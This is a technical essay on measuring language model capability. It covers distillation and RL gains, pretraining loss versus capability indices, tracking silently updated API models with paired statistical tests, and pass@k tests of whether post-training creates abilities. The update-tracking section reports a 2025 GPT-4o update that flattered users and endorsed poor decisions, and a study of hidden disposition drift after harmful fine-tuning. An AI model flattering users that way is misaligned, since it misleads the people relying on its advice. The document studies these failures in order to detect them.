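| RL alone | GPQA Diamond | 75.8% | 55.0% |
| 800,000 examples | AIME 2024 | 78.1% | 72.6% |
| 800,000 examples | GPQA Diamond | 71.2% | 62.1% |

The choice of base changed AIME scores by 31 points with RL alone, but by less than 6 with distillation. A base that rarely solves a problem gives RL little to reinforce, whereas a distilled model can learn from correct solutions it could not have found itself. The two RL runs did not use identical settings, so the figures are only a rough guide. The distilled models differed more on GPQA Diamond, by 9 points. One plausible reason is that science questions require more factual knowledge, which a model acquires mainly in pretraining.

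DeepSeek's early experiments also suggest that RL's effectiveness depends on the base model. RL alone did not meaningfully improve the AIME performance of a 7-billion-parameter model or a 16-billion-parameter mixture of experts, whose answers grew longer but became repetitive. DeepSeek concluded that the method requires a larger model. But DeepSeek also succeeded with Qwen2-Math-7B, which suggests that heavy training on mathematics can partly make up for small size.

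A small distilled model can beat a larger model on some benchmarks and trail it on others. DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 28.9% on AIME 2024, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o. But it scored 33.8% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 49.9% for GPT-4o, and its LiveCodeBench score was about half of GPT-4o's.

These students still improved far more than the imitation models of 2023, which copied ChatGPT's style without closing much of the gap in ability. The new training set was much larger, at 4.3 billion tokens compared with at most 150 million. It also contained long worked solutions, and DeepSeek kept only the reasoning examples that reached correct answers. The newer bases were probably stronger too. Each of these differences could explain some of the larger improvement, but DeepSeek did not test them separately.

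### Olmo 3 as a stage-by-stage comparison

It is hard to say how much each stage of R1's training contributed, because DeepSeek restarted from V3-Base halfway through. For example, DeepSeek trained Dev3 from V3-Base, partly on Dev2's outputs, so the difference between the two models is not the effect of adding fine-tuning to Dev2.

Olmo 3 Think has a simpler history, because the same weights went through each training stage in turn and the Allen Institute for AI released the model after every stage. Each gain that Ettinger and colleagues report is therefore the effect of one stage on the model it started from.

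Comparing Olmo 3 Think with Olmo 3 Instruct helps to isolate the effect of the training data. Comparing it with Olmo 3 RL-Zero does the same for the stages before RL, and comparing it with Olmo 3.1 Think does the same for the length of the RL run.

How much a stage adds still depends on the order of the stages. RL that follows fine-tuning starts from a model that already solves more problems, so the gain from RL in the Think sequence need not match the gain in RL-Zero. Because the training data is public, outsiders can at least check whether a gain came from practice on similar questions or from leaked test questions, which they can't do for R1 or the Qwen models because their developers have not released the full training data.

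## Equal pretraining loss, unequal scores at OpenAI and Anthropic

Outsiders cannot inspect the weights of GPT and Claude models as they can those of DeepSeek, Qwen and Olmo. But in November and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published the pretraining losses of many of their models. Loss is one measure of pretraining quality, so these figures allow a looser comparison between models whose bases predict text equally well, though equal loss does not prove that two models share a base.

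### The published figures

Kaplan's response to Pachocki also gave scores for both companies' models on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The losses and AECI scores below come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post. As a check, the last column gives scores and uncertainty intervals from Epoch AI's public index. "Claude 3.6 Sonnet" is the informal name for Anthropic's October 2024 update of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

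| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI | Public ECI (interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.3 (118–131) |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 (140–144) |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 (144–149) |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 (131–139) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 | 130 (fixed) |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134.1 (129–139) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 141.6 (138–143) |

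GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher on AECI. At the rate the best public score has been rising, that is more than a year of progress. When Epoch AI launched its *Epoch Capabilities Index*, 5 points on it corresponded roughly to a doubling of the length of task that a model could complete in METR's tests. If that held across the whole range, a 22-point gap would mean tasks about 20 times as long.

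GPT-4.5 has the lowest pretraining loss of the four OpenAI models but ranks third by score, 5.5 points behind o1 and 12 behind o3.

### How the companies produced the numbers

OpenAI measures loss on its own code because it can keep that code out of training, whereas public test questions often leak into the training data. This explanation comes from a summary of an OpenAI discussion about GPT-4.5 by Weights & Biases, a machine-learning tools company.

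A loss of 0.904 means the model typically gives the correct token a probability of e^−0.904, or about 40%. The figure is 42% for GPT-4.5 and 47% for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model in November 2026.

The losses in the table can rank models within a company but not across companies. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's warning that each company uses its own data and units, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable. Anthropic's figure of 0.279 therefore does not mean that its base models predict text three times as well as OpenAI's.

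According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on Anthropic's evaluations of its Mythos Preview model, AECI includes Anthropic's internal benchmarks as well as external ones. Outsiders therefore cannot fully reproduce it. For the seven models in the table, AECI is within about 2 points of the public index. That agreement is reassuring, but the two indices are not independent if they share some benchmarks.

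机器之心 notes that Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal configurations and OpenAI's models in their public ones. This probably favours Claude in comparisons between the companies, so Claude Fable 5.2's 3-point lead over GPT-6.2 Astra (179.4 to 176.4) is weak evidence that Fable is better. The difference in configurations matters much less for the gap between GPT-4o and o3, because Anthropic tested both in their public configurations.

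### What explains the gaps at equal loss

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to RL. That is probably right, but the scores also reflect how much computation each model used per answer. GPT-4o answers directly, while o1 and o3 write long chains of reasoning first. The public scores for o1 and o3 come from their "high" reasoning settings, and the score for Claude 3.7 Sonnet comes from a setting with 64,000 thinking tokens.

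Separating these two causes requires scores at matched token budgets. Extra tokens alone probably would not close the gap, since voting over 16 answers barely improved GPT-4o in DeepSeek's test. RL appears to have trained the later models to make good use of extra tokens that GPT-4o would gain little from.

Both o1 and o3 reason at length, so comparing them excludes the effect of switching from direct answers to long reasoning. At nearly equal loss, o3 scores 6.5 points higher than o1 on AECI and 4.5 points higher on the public index, where the two models' intervals barely overlap. The remaining gap could come from more RL, better training data or longer answers.

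Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 reasons at length, but GPT-4.5 has the better base, with a loss 0.028 lower. It scores 10 points higher, so better pretraining seems to have raised capability, though its post-training was also newer. The move from GPT-4o to o1 brought a larger gain, 15.5 points, with no measured improvement in loss.

Claude's gains are smaller. The 2.9-point difference between Claude 3.5 and 3.6 Sonnet is well within the public index's uncertainty. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored another 7.6 points higher, but it introduced an extended thinking mode, so this gain too may reflect both better training and longer answers.

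#### A larger sample of open models

A few pairs of models from two companies could be unusual. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, looked for the same pattern in 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to about 1 trillion parameters. Ivanov measured the loss of each model's base on the same texts, corrected for differences in tokenizers, and fitted

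ECI = a + b × (base loss) + c × (release date).

Among models whose bases have equal loss, scores rise by an estimated 6.9 points a year (the coefficient c, with a 95% interval from 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight score rose by 13.3 points a year over the reasoning era, so progress at fixed loss was about 52% as fast as progress overall (interval 35% to 75%).

All 19 models are reasoning models, so the one-time switch to long reasoning cannot account for this trend. But "release date" stands for everything that changed over time apart from the base's loss, which includes not only better RL but also longer answers, training on the outputs of stronger models, and more training on tasks like those in the benchmarks. Ivanov is also unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models.

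### The fall in loss since early 2026

Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's pretraining loss changed little between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5.2 in December 2025, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. Over that period, OpenAI's score on the public index rose from 125.8 to 152.0. Epoch AI finds that the best score from any developer began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, and that this change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a stronger focus on RL.

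Then loss began to fall much faster. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, at METR, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures, with the break between them in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and by 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast, though 机器之心 gives METR's range for that ratio as roughly 4 to 10. At the old rate, going from GPT-4o's 0.904 to GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 would have taken six and a half years. OpenAI's latest internal model, which METR left out of the fit, has a still lower loss of 0.732.

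Pachocki connects this fall to new abilities. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*, a Chinese summary of Pachocki's post, lists the levels:

- At about 0.99, GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation.
- At about 0.91, GPT-4 could reason well step by step, which led to the o-series reasoning models.
- Below 0.8, models developed far stronger abilities in cybersecurity and advanced mathematics.
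- At about 0.76, they began to solve mathematics problems that had been open for years.

On this account, o1 and o3 do not count against pretraining, because RL only drew out an ability that GPT-4's pretraining had already created. The low-loss models are better evidence for Pachocki's view, since years of post-training on bases near 0.9 had not produced the same results. But OpenAI also kept improving its post-training in 2026, so the dates alone are not enough to determine how much pretraining and post-training each contributed. It was also easier to assign the levels afterwards than it would have been to forecast them. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

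Small falls in loss may also matter more than they seem to. Text is partly unpredictable, so loss has a floor that no model can get below, and nobody knows where that floor is. If it is 0.70 for OpenAI's code, GPT-4o's loss is 0.204 above the floor and GPT-6.2 Astra's is 0.061 above it, so the avoidable part of the loss fell by 70%. If the floor is 0.30, the avoidable part fell by only 24%.

#### Anthropic's recent models

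Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though the decline accelerated less than OpenAI's. It fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, about 0.020 a year. By November an internal model had reached 0.225, a drop of about 0.043 a year since April, twice the earlier rate. The table gives the 2026 models for which 机器之心 lists both figures.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
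|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model, August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model, November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Among these models, lower loss nearly always goes with a higher score, which fits Kaplan's view that loss is useful for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining. The exception is the August internal model, which had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but also a lower score. Fable 5.1 scored 4.7 points higher than Fable 5, though its loss was only 0.002 lower.

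### Why the capability indices did not speed up as much

If loss determined capability in a fixed way, a sevenfold acceleration in the decline of loss should have produced a similar acceleration in benchmark scores. METR found none in the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's AECI scores are consistent with that finding, rising by about 2 points a month from GPT-4o to o3, when loss was flat, and by about 1.4 points a month from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra. This is only a rough check, because the later period includes some ten months before loss started to fall.

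At Anthropic the two measures changed by more similar amounts. dprkay redrew a chart of AECI scores from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and found that the data fit a jump at the first Mythos model followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. This reanalysis is informal and uses only a few points, and outsiders have little else to check it against. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

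One possible reason for the mismatch is the earlier hypothesis that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, which loss does not capture. Another is that benchmarks no longer measure the strongest models well. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that the abilities most useful for AI research are becoming harder to measure even as they improve quickly. If the tests are running out of hard questions, an index could miss a real acceleration. OpenAI's loss figures may also exaggerate the change.

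### Objections to the loss measurements

OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published figures may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens, a model that predicts the code as well as before will have the same total loss spread over fewer tokens, so its loss per token will rise from 0.91 to about 0.96. GPT-4o's 0.904 would then be a real improvement of about 6%, instead of the less than 1% in the raw figures. The flat stretch might therefore be partly an artefact of the tokenizer change. Comparisons between models that share a tokenizer are not affected.

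Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI progress, worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits the held-out sample is small. Ord also objects that OpenAI measures loss only on code. Recent models train on more code, so their loss on code could fall much faster than on other text.

Ivanov tested that second objection on the open-weight models by measuring loss separately on web text, code and a miscellaneous mix, all written after the models' training data ended. The three measures correlated strongly, and the choice among them hardly changed the result. This weakens the objection but does not settle it for OpenAI, whose sample comes from a single company's codebase.

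Training choices can also change loss without changing the finished model much. According to 机器之心, Kaplan's examples include how a developer lowers the learning rate (the size of each weight update) near the end of pretraining, and whether the test text is formatted like the training text. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that could never produce the letter Z would have infinite loss on any text containing one, but could still be highly capable. A difference as small as the 0.002 between o1 and o3 may therefore reflect such details, but the fall from 0.904 to 0.761 is much harder to explain that way.

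## Tracking a deployed model through successive updates

A developer can replace the weights behind a commercial model without changing its name. Programs request the model by name through an API, and the developer decides which weights to run. DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) lists eleven upgrades to the model behind the name "deepseek-chat" between May 2024 and April 2026, which took it from V2 through V3 to V4. Some developers also offer snapshots, which are dated versions that stay fixed, so testers can compare an old version with a new one.

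### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared OpenAI's March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 on eight tasks. They used the same prompts for both and a low temperature to limit randomness. The table gives the results for seven of the tasks, in per cent. On the eighth, a set of visual puzzles, GPT-4 improved by about 2 percentage points.

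| Task | Measure | March | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this number prime? | Correct | 84.0 | 51.1 |
| Count the "happy" numbers in a range | Correct | 83.6 | 35.2 |
| Easy programming problems | Code runs as written and passes | 52.0 | 10.0 |
| Questions that need several Wikipedia searches | Exact match | 1.2 | 37.8 |
| US medical licensing exam | Correct | 86.6 | 82.4 |
| Opinion polls | Answered | 97.6 | 22.1 |
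| Sensitive questions | Answered | 21.0 | 5.0 |

Many readers took the first version of the paper as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor replied that the paper showed a change in behaviour but gave no evidence of lost ability. All 500 numbers in the original primality test were prime, so a model could score 100% by always answering yes. They tested 500 composite numbers with no small factors and found that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". The March version listed the divisions it needed to do and then gave an answer without doing them.

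Chen and colleagues then revised the paper, adding 500 composite numbers, and the table above uses the revised results. They support much of the reply. The June version classified 99.7% of the numbers as composite. The March version's 84% may overstate its skill, because about two-thirds of the composite numbers in the tested range are even or end in 5 and can be identified from the last digit. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded those numbers, which probably explains why the March version did so much worse in their test.

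GPT-4's programming score fell by 42 points between the March and June versions because the June version had begun to wrap its code in formatting marks, which stopped it from running. When Chen and colleagues stripped out the extra text, the June version passed 70% of the problems and the March version 52%, so GPT-4 had become better at writing correct code.

The happy-number result is harder to dismiss. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1. Asked to reason step by step, the March version wrote about 2,160 characters per answer, while the June version wrote 10. When the prompt did not ask for reasoning, the March version scored 27.0% and the June version 32.0%. The June version was no worse at answering directly, but it had stopped writing out its reasoning when asked. A different prompt might have restored the reasoning, and only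 testing other prompts could show whether the ability was still there.

Narayanan and Kapoor point out that this distinction is little help to someone whose software depends on the old behaviour. In one test, the prompt asked for a yes or no in square brackets. The June version capitalised the first letter of its answer, and the score for following the instruction fell from 99.5% to 0.5%. Other changes were improvements. A popular jailbreak prompt got direct answers to 78% of sensitive questions in March and 31% in June.

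### Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and R1

Anthropic released two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in June and October 2024, and later reported the same pretraining loss for both. Anthropic's scores for the model rose from 33.4% to 49.0% on SWE-bench Verified. On τ-bench, which tests whether a model can use tools to help customers, they rose from 62.6% to 69.2% on retail tasks and from 36.0% to 46.0% on airline tasks. These gains are large for an update that added only 2.9 points on AECI.

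With the October version, Anthropic also introduced computer use, in which the model looks at screenshots and controls the mouse and keyboard. The model scored 14.9% on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks. The feature was new, so there is no June score to measure a gain against.

DeepSeek updated V3 and R1 in 2025, and dated scores are available for the old and new versions of each. The AIME row uses the 2024 contest for V3 and the 2025 contest for R1, and the LiveCodeBench problem sets also differ between the two models, so scores are comparable only between versions of the same model.

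| Benchmark | V3 | V3-0324 | R1 | R1-0528 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 39.6 | 59.4 | 70.0 | 87.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | 59.1 | 68.4 | 71.5 | 81.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 39.2 | 49.2 | 63.5 | 73.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | 75.9 | 81.2 | 84.0 | 85.0 |

V3-0324 has the same base as V3, according to the Chinese technology site 苏米客, and DeepSeek improved it with RL techniques from R1. The update closed about half the gap between V3 and R1 on AIME 2024. Users of "deepseek-chat" received it automatically.

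R1-0528 also kept its predecessor's base, according to the model-sharing site ModelScope. But its answers on AIME grew from 12,000 tokens per question to 23,000, according to a copy of DeepSeek's model card hosted by FriendliAI. Longer reasoning probably accounts for some of its 17.5-point gain on AIME. On SimpleQA, which tests obscure facts, R1-0528 scored slightly lower than its predecessor, 27.8% against 30.1%.

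In Epoch AI's tests, the R1-0528 update raised R1's score from 69% to 76% on GPQA Diamond and from 53% to 66% on a mock version of AIME. These gains were somewhat smaller than those DeepSeek reported. R1's ECI score rose only from 139 to 141, so someone who followed the index alone could have concluded that little had changed.

Later V3 releases are harder to interpret because they had extra pretraining. V3.1 replaced V3 and R1 on the API in August 2025 and scored 66.0% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 49.2% for R1. A month later, DeepSeek released another version to reduce the mixing of Chinese and English and improve agent performance. It replaced that version after a week.

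### V4-Flash in 2026

A 2026 update to V4-Flash gives a cleaner comparison because DeepSeek confirmed that the base stayed the same. DeepSeek released a preview in April and an official version on 31 July. It said the official version kept the same architecture and size and "was only re-post-trained". The scores below come from FriendliAI's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731*, another copy of a DeepSeek model card.

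| Benchmark | April preview | 31 July version |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (work in a command line) | 61.8 | 82.7 |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 7.3 | 54.4 |
| CyberGym (software vulnerabilities) | 38.7 | 76.7 |
| Toolathlon-Verified (use of many tools) | 49.7 | 70.3 |
| Agents' Last Exam (agent tasks) | 15.8 | 25.2 |

The July version also beat the April preview of V4-Pro, a larger model, on all nine benchmarks in the model card. The smaller model's CyberGym score nearly doubled from its own April preview, so a safety review of that preview would have badly underestimated what the same base could do three months later.

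DeepSeek describes the test setup only for the July version, so a better scaffold may explain part of the jump on DeepSWE. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent benchmarking company, also found that the July version improved on the preview. Its Terminal-Bench score rose by 17 points, and its score on the company's overall index rose from 40 to 50. On a set of realistic work tasks, its Elo rating rose from 1189 to 1559, which implies that it would win about 89% of direct comparisons with the preview.

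Knowledge hardly changed. GPQA Diamond rose by 1 point, and accuracy on a factual recall test stayed at 37%, although the July version was less likely to invent an answer when it didn't know one. Longer answers can't explain the gains either, because the July version used 12% fewer output tokens across the index. R1-0528, by contrast, improved while writing much more.

DeepSeek made two more changes under existing names within six weeks. On 13 August it updated V4-Pro, whose DeepSWE score rose from 12.8% to 62.7%. On 10 September it retired V4-Flash and temporarily redirected requests for "deepseek-v4-flash" to V4.1-Flash, which has a new architecture. A program that requested "deepseek-v4-flash" from April to mid-September would have used three different models, and only the first two shared a base.

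### What updates can make worse

An update can improve the capability its developer targeted while making others worse. OpenAI presented the November 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o as better at creative writing. In OpenAI's own tests, it scored lower than the August snapshot on GPQA (46.0% versus 53.1%) and MATH (68.5% versus 75.9%), while its score on a basic coding test stayed at 90.2%. Users doing scientific work had good reason to keep the August snapshot.

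OpenAI's best-known behavioural regression was a GPT-4o update, released on 25 April 2025, that flattered users and endorsed poor decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. The company said that its standard evaluations and small user trials had looked good. A few expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the release process had no specific test for sycophancy. A new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably weakened the signals that limited flattery.

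In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) systematically measured such side effects. They trained seven instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families further on legal or medical data, and tested each on 28 benchmarks before and after. They grouped the results by what a model can do with an ideal prompt, what it does by default, and how reliably it follows instructions and formats.

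This breadth is useful because a standard check can miss a decline. After one 80-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on legal data, its scores on MMLU-Pro and instruction following rose by less than 1%, but its performance in other languages fell by 16.4%. In the worst cases across all the models, supervised fine-tuning cut multilingual scores by 29.4% and willingness to attempt incomplete requests by 54.9%. These are percentages of each model's original score, not percentage points.

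In Thede and colleagues' controlled comparison on matched data, supervised fine-tuning reduced scores by 12.7% on average and DPO by only 2.7%. Applying DPO after supervised fine-tuning recovered some of the losses. Limiting how far the weights could move reduced both the losses and the gains in legal skill. The researchers studied customers adapting finished models, so their figures don't show how often a developer's own updates do similar damage.

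Safety behaviour can also change without showing up in a standard test. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Jerry Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned two small models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. With reasoning on, one of the models behaved normally until 90% of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, the same model's answers got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. Testing only the default setting would have missed the change, so both settings need testing after an update.

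### Testing an update

The first step is to request a dated version of the model instead of a general name, so that the version being tested stays fixed. Jerry Kaplan cites a 2026 study by Kirgis and colleagues that tested ChatGPT-5 twice through the same API name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. If the developer offers no fixed version, the tester can run the same questions at regular intervals and look for sudden changes. *ChatLog* (2023) tracked ChatGPT this way and found notable shifts from March to April and from June to July, with stable results in between. ChatGPT's score on a reading test fell from 58.1% to 48.2% in the first shift, which suggests that the model was updated.

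The test questions should be private, since a developer may train the next version on public ones. The questions and all test settings should also stay the same from one update to the next. Saving the full answers lets a tester rescore old and new ones together if a formatting change breaks the scoring program, as happened with GPT-4's code.

The tester should run the old version twice, because any difference between those runs is noise. In Chen and colleagues' study, GPT-3.5 changed 27% of its answers to opinion polls between March and June. Two runs of the March version disagreed on only 2.8% of answers, and two runs of the June version disagreed on 7.0%, so randomness explains little of the change.

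The tester can then compare the two versions question by question. Suppose the old version answers 350 of 500 questions correctly and the new one 375, a gain from 70% to 75%. The results might break down like this:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 320 | 30 |
| **Old version wrong** | 55 | 95 |

Only the 85 questions on which the result changed carry information about which version is better. If the update had made no difference overall, each of those changes would be equally likely to go either way. McNemar's test measures how far the split departs from even:

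χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (55 − 30)² / (55 + 30) = 625 / 85 ≈ 7.35,

where b is the number of questions newly right and c the number newly wrong. The p-value is about 0.007, so chance alone would rarely produce so uneven a split. Treating the two scores as independent would give a standard error of 2.8 points for the difference and a p-value of about 0.08, which misses the usual 5% level. The paired test is more sensitive because it ignores the 415 questions on which the versions had the same result.

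The total number of changed answers is also useful. The 5-point gain in this example includes 30 new failures, which may all be in one subject. GPT-4's medical exam score fell by 4.2 points, but 12.2% of its answers changed. A tester who checks many subjects separately should expect some false alarms, since about one in twenty subjects with no real change will still show a significant difference at the 5% level.

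Jerry Kaplan's test includes six versions of most questions but treats each group of six as a single unit, because a model that gets one version wrong will probably get the others wrong. Counting each version separately would make the result look more certain than it is.

Published totals are sometimes enough to apply the test without the individual answers. Of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 167 and the October version solved 245. The evidence for a real gain would be weakest if the October version had failed all 167 problems the June version solved and solved 245 others. Even then, χ² would be 78² / 412 ≈ 14.8, with a p-value of about 0.0001. Random variation in which problems changed therefore can't plausibly explain the gain, though a difference in test setup still could.

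### How small updates add up

Small changes that a test misses can add up to a large one over several updates. Suppose an update makes 35 of the 500 questions newly right and 50 newly wrong. The score falls by 3 points, but χ² is only 2.65 and the p-value about 0.10, so a reviewer who compares the new version only with the previous one would probably approve the update. After four such updates, the score is 12 points below where it started. If 40 questions are newly right and 100 newly wrong compared with the original version, χ² is 25.7 and the decline is clear.

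The remedy is to compare every update with a fixed reference version as well as with its predecessor. This takes some planning, because developers withdraw old versions. DeepSeek offered V3.2-Speciale, an experimental variant, for only two weeks in December 2025. For a closed model, the tester has to save the reference version's answers while that version is still available. For an open model, keeping a copy of the weights is better, because the tester can later ask the old version new questions.

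Gains accumulate in the same way. DeepSeek's Flash models went from 15.8% on Agents' Last Exam in April 2026 to 25.2% in July, 31.8% in September, when the architecture changed, and 35.4% in October. The largest step was 9.4 points, so a rule requiring a new review only after a 10-point jump between releases would never have triggered one, even though the score more than doubled in six months.

Changes can also interact within a single update. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o combined several modifications, including the new reward from user ratings and changes to how the model used memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but OpenAI concluded that together they may have caused the flattery. The finished version therefore needs its own test against the reference.

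## Testing whether post-training adds abilities or makes them easier to reach

DeepSeek's July 2026 update raised V4-Flash's DeepSWE score from 7.3% to 54.4% without changing the base. The new post-training may have given the model an ability it lacked, or it may have made the model reliable at something the base could already do occasionally. An ordinary test score doesn't distinguish between these cases, because a model that solves a problem once in 200 tries will usually fail a single attempt, as will a model that can never solve it.

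### Elicitation and creation

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, propose a distinction that researchers can test. They call the set of behaviours a base model can produce within a finite budget its accessible support. Post-training elicits a capability if it makes behaviours in that set more likely, and creates one if it adds behaviours to the set. The budget has to be finite because a language model gives almost every possible text some tiny probability, so with unlimited attempts the base could produce almost any solution. The boundary of the set depends on the number of attempts, the sampling settings and how the tester judges success, so a claim that post-training elicited or created a capability has to state all three.

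In theory, elicitation alone can greatly raise a model's score. RL often maximises reward minus β times a penalty for moving away from the base. The ideal solution multiplies the base's probability for each answer by exp(reward/β), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If right answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, the odds of a right answer rise by a factor of e^(1/β). With β = 0.1 that factor is about 22,000, so a success rate of 0.1% becomes 96%, though a rate of exactly zero stays at zero. Real training doesn't reach this ideal solution, but the formula shows that a huge jump in score is not, on its own, evidence of a new ability.

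Li and Liu also describe abilities behind a "barrier", where a model must get several unlikely steps right in a row. Suppose a task has three steps and the base model gets each right once in 1,000 tries. If only the final result can be checked, a success takes about a billion attempts. If each step can be checked before the next begins, it takes about 3,000 tries. Search, tools or feedback on intermediate steps can therefore make an ability reachable when ordinary sampling can't.

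### The pass@k measure

The usual test gives the base model many attempts at a problem and measures pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. A base model that solves a problem in 5% of attempts has a pass@100 of 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%.

Testers don't know the true success rate, so they sample n answers (at least k), count the c correct ones and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

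where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct answer. With 10 answers, 2 of them correct, C(8, 3)/C(10, 3) is 56/120, so pass@3 is about 53%. Putting the observed success rate of 20% into 1 − (1 − p)³ would give 49%, and this shortcut is too low on average. A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its problems.

If post-training only makes existing abilities easier to reach, the base model should catch up with the trained model on pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k tries, as k grows. If post-training adds abilities, the trained model should stay ahead at every k that is practical to test. The base model can also overtake the trained one. Suppose the base model solves each of two problems in 10% of tries, while the trained model always solves one and never solves the other. Training has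 then raised pass@1 from 10% to 50% but cut pass@100 from almost 100% to 50%.

### Base models that overtook their RL-trained versions

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Their main mathematics tests used Qwen2.5 bases with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B. They compared each base with a version trained by RL alone on problems with checkable answers. Both models received the same prompt, without solved examples, and made up to 128 or 1,024 attempts per problem. The RL versions led with one attempt (k = 1), but the bases overtook them after tens or hundreds. On Minerva, which includes many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base led by about 9 points at k = 128. The programming tests started from instruction-tuned or distilled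 models, so they don't show what RL adds to a pretrained base.

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves and tested it on 821 competition problems that they had kept out of training.

| RL steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, and most of the loss in pass@256 came later. But on MATH-500, models trained briefly with six different RL algorithms all had a slightly higher pass@256 than the base model (96.4% to 97.4%, compared with 96.2%).

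The RL-trained models solved few problems that their base models had not. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its RL version solved 19, all of which the base had also solved. Yue and colleagues also report that the base gave the RL model's solutions high probability, which suggests that the base could have written them itself, but they checked only two problems, so this adds little evidence.

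*Spurious Rewards*, a 2025 paper by Shao, Li and colleagues, suggests that base models have unused ability. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its MATH-500 score still rose by about 21 points, compared with about 29 for correct rewards. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so this training must have brought out something already in the base model. After training, the model wrote out its reasoning as computer code more often. Random rewards often failed to help Llama and Olmo models, so the result may reflect Qwen's pretraining more than reinforcement learning in general.

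In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du sample answers from a base model without training it. Their method repeatedly rewrites parts of an answer and favours versions to which the model assigns high probability. Without using an answer key, it nearly matched RL-trained models on several benchmarks and beat them on some. It requires extra computation for every answer.

### Lucky guesses

A model can reach a right answer through wrong reasoning, and this becomes more likely with more attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time.

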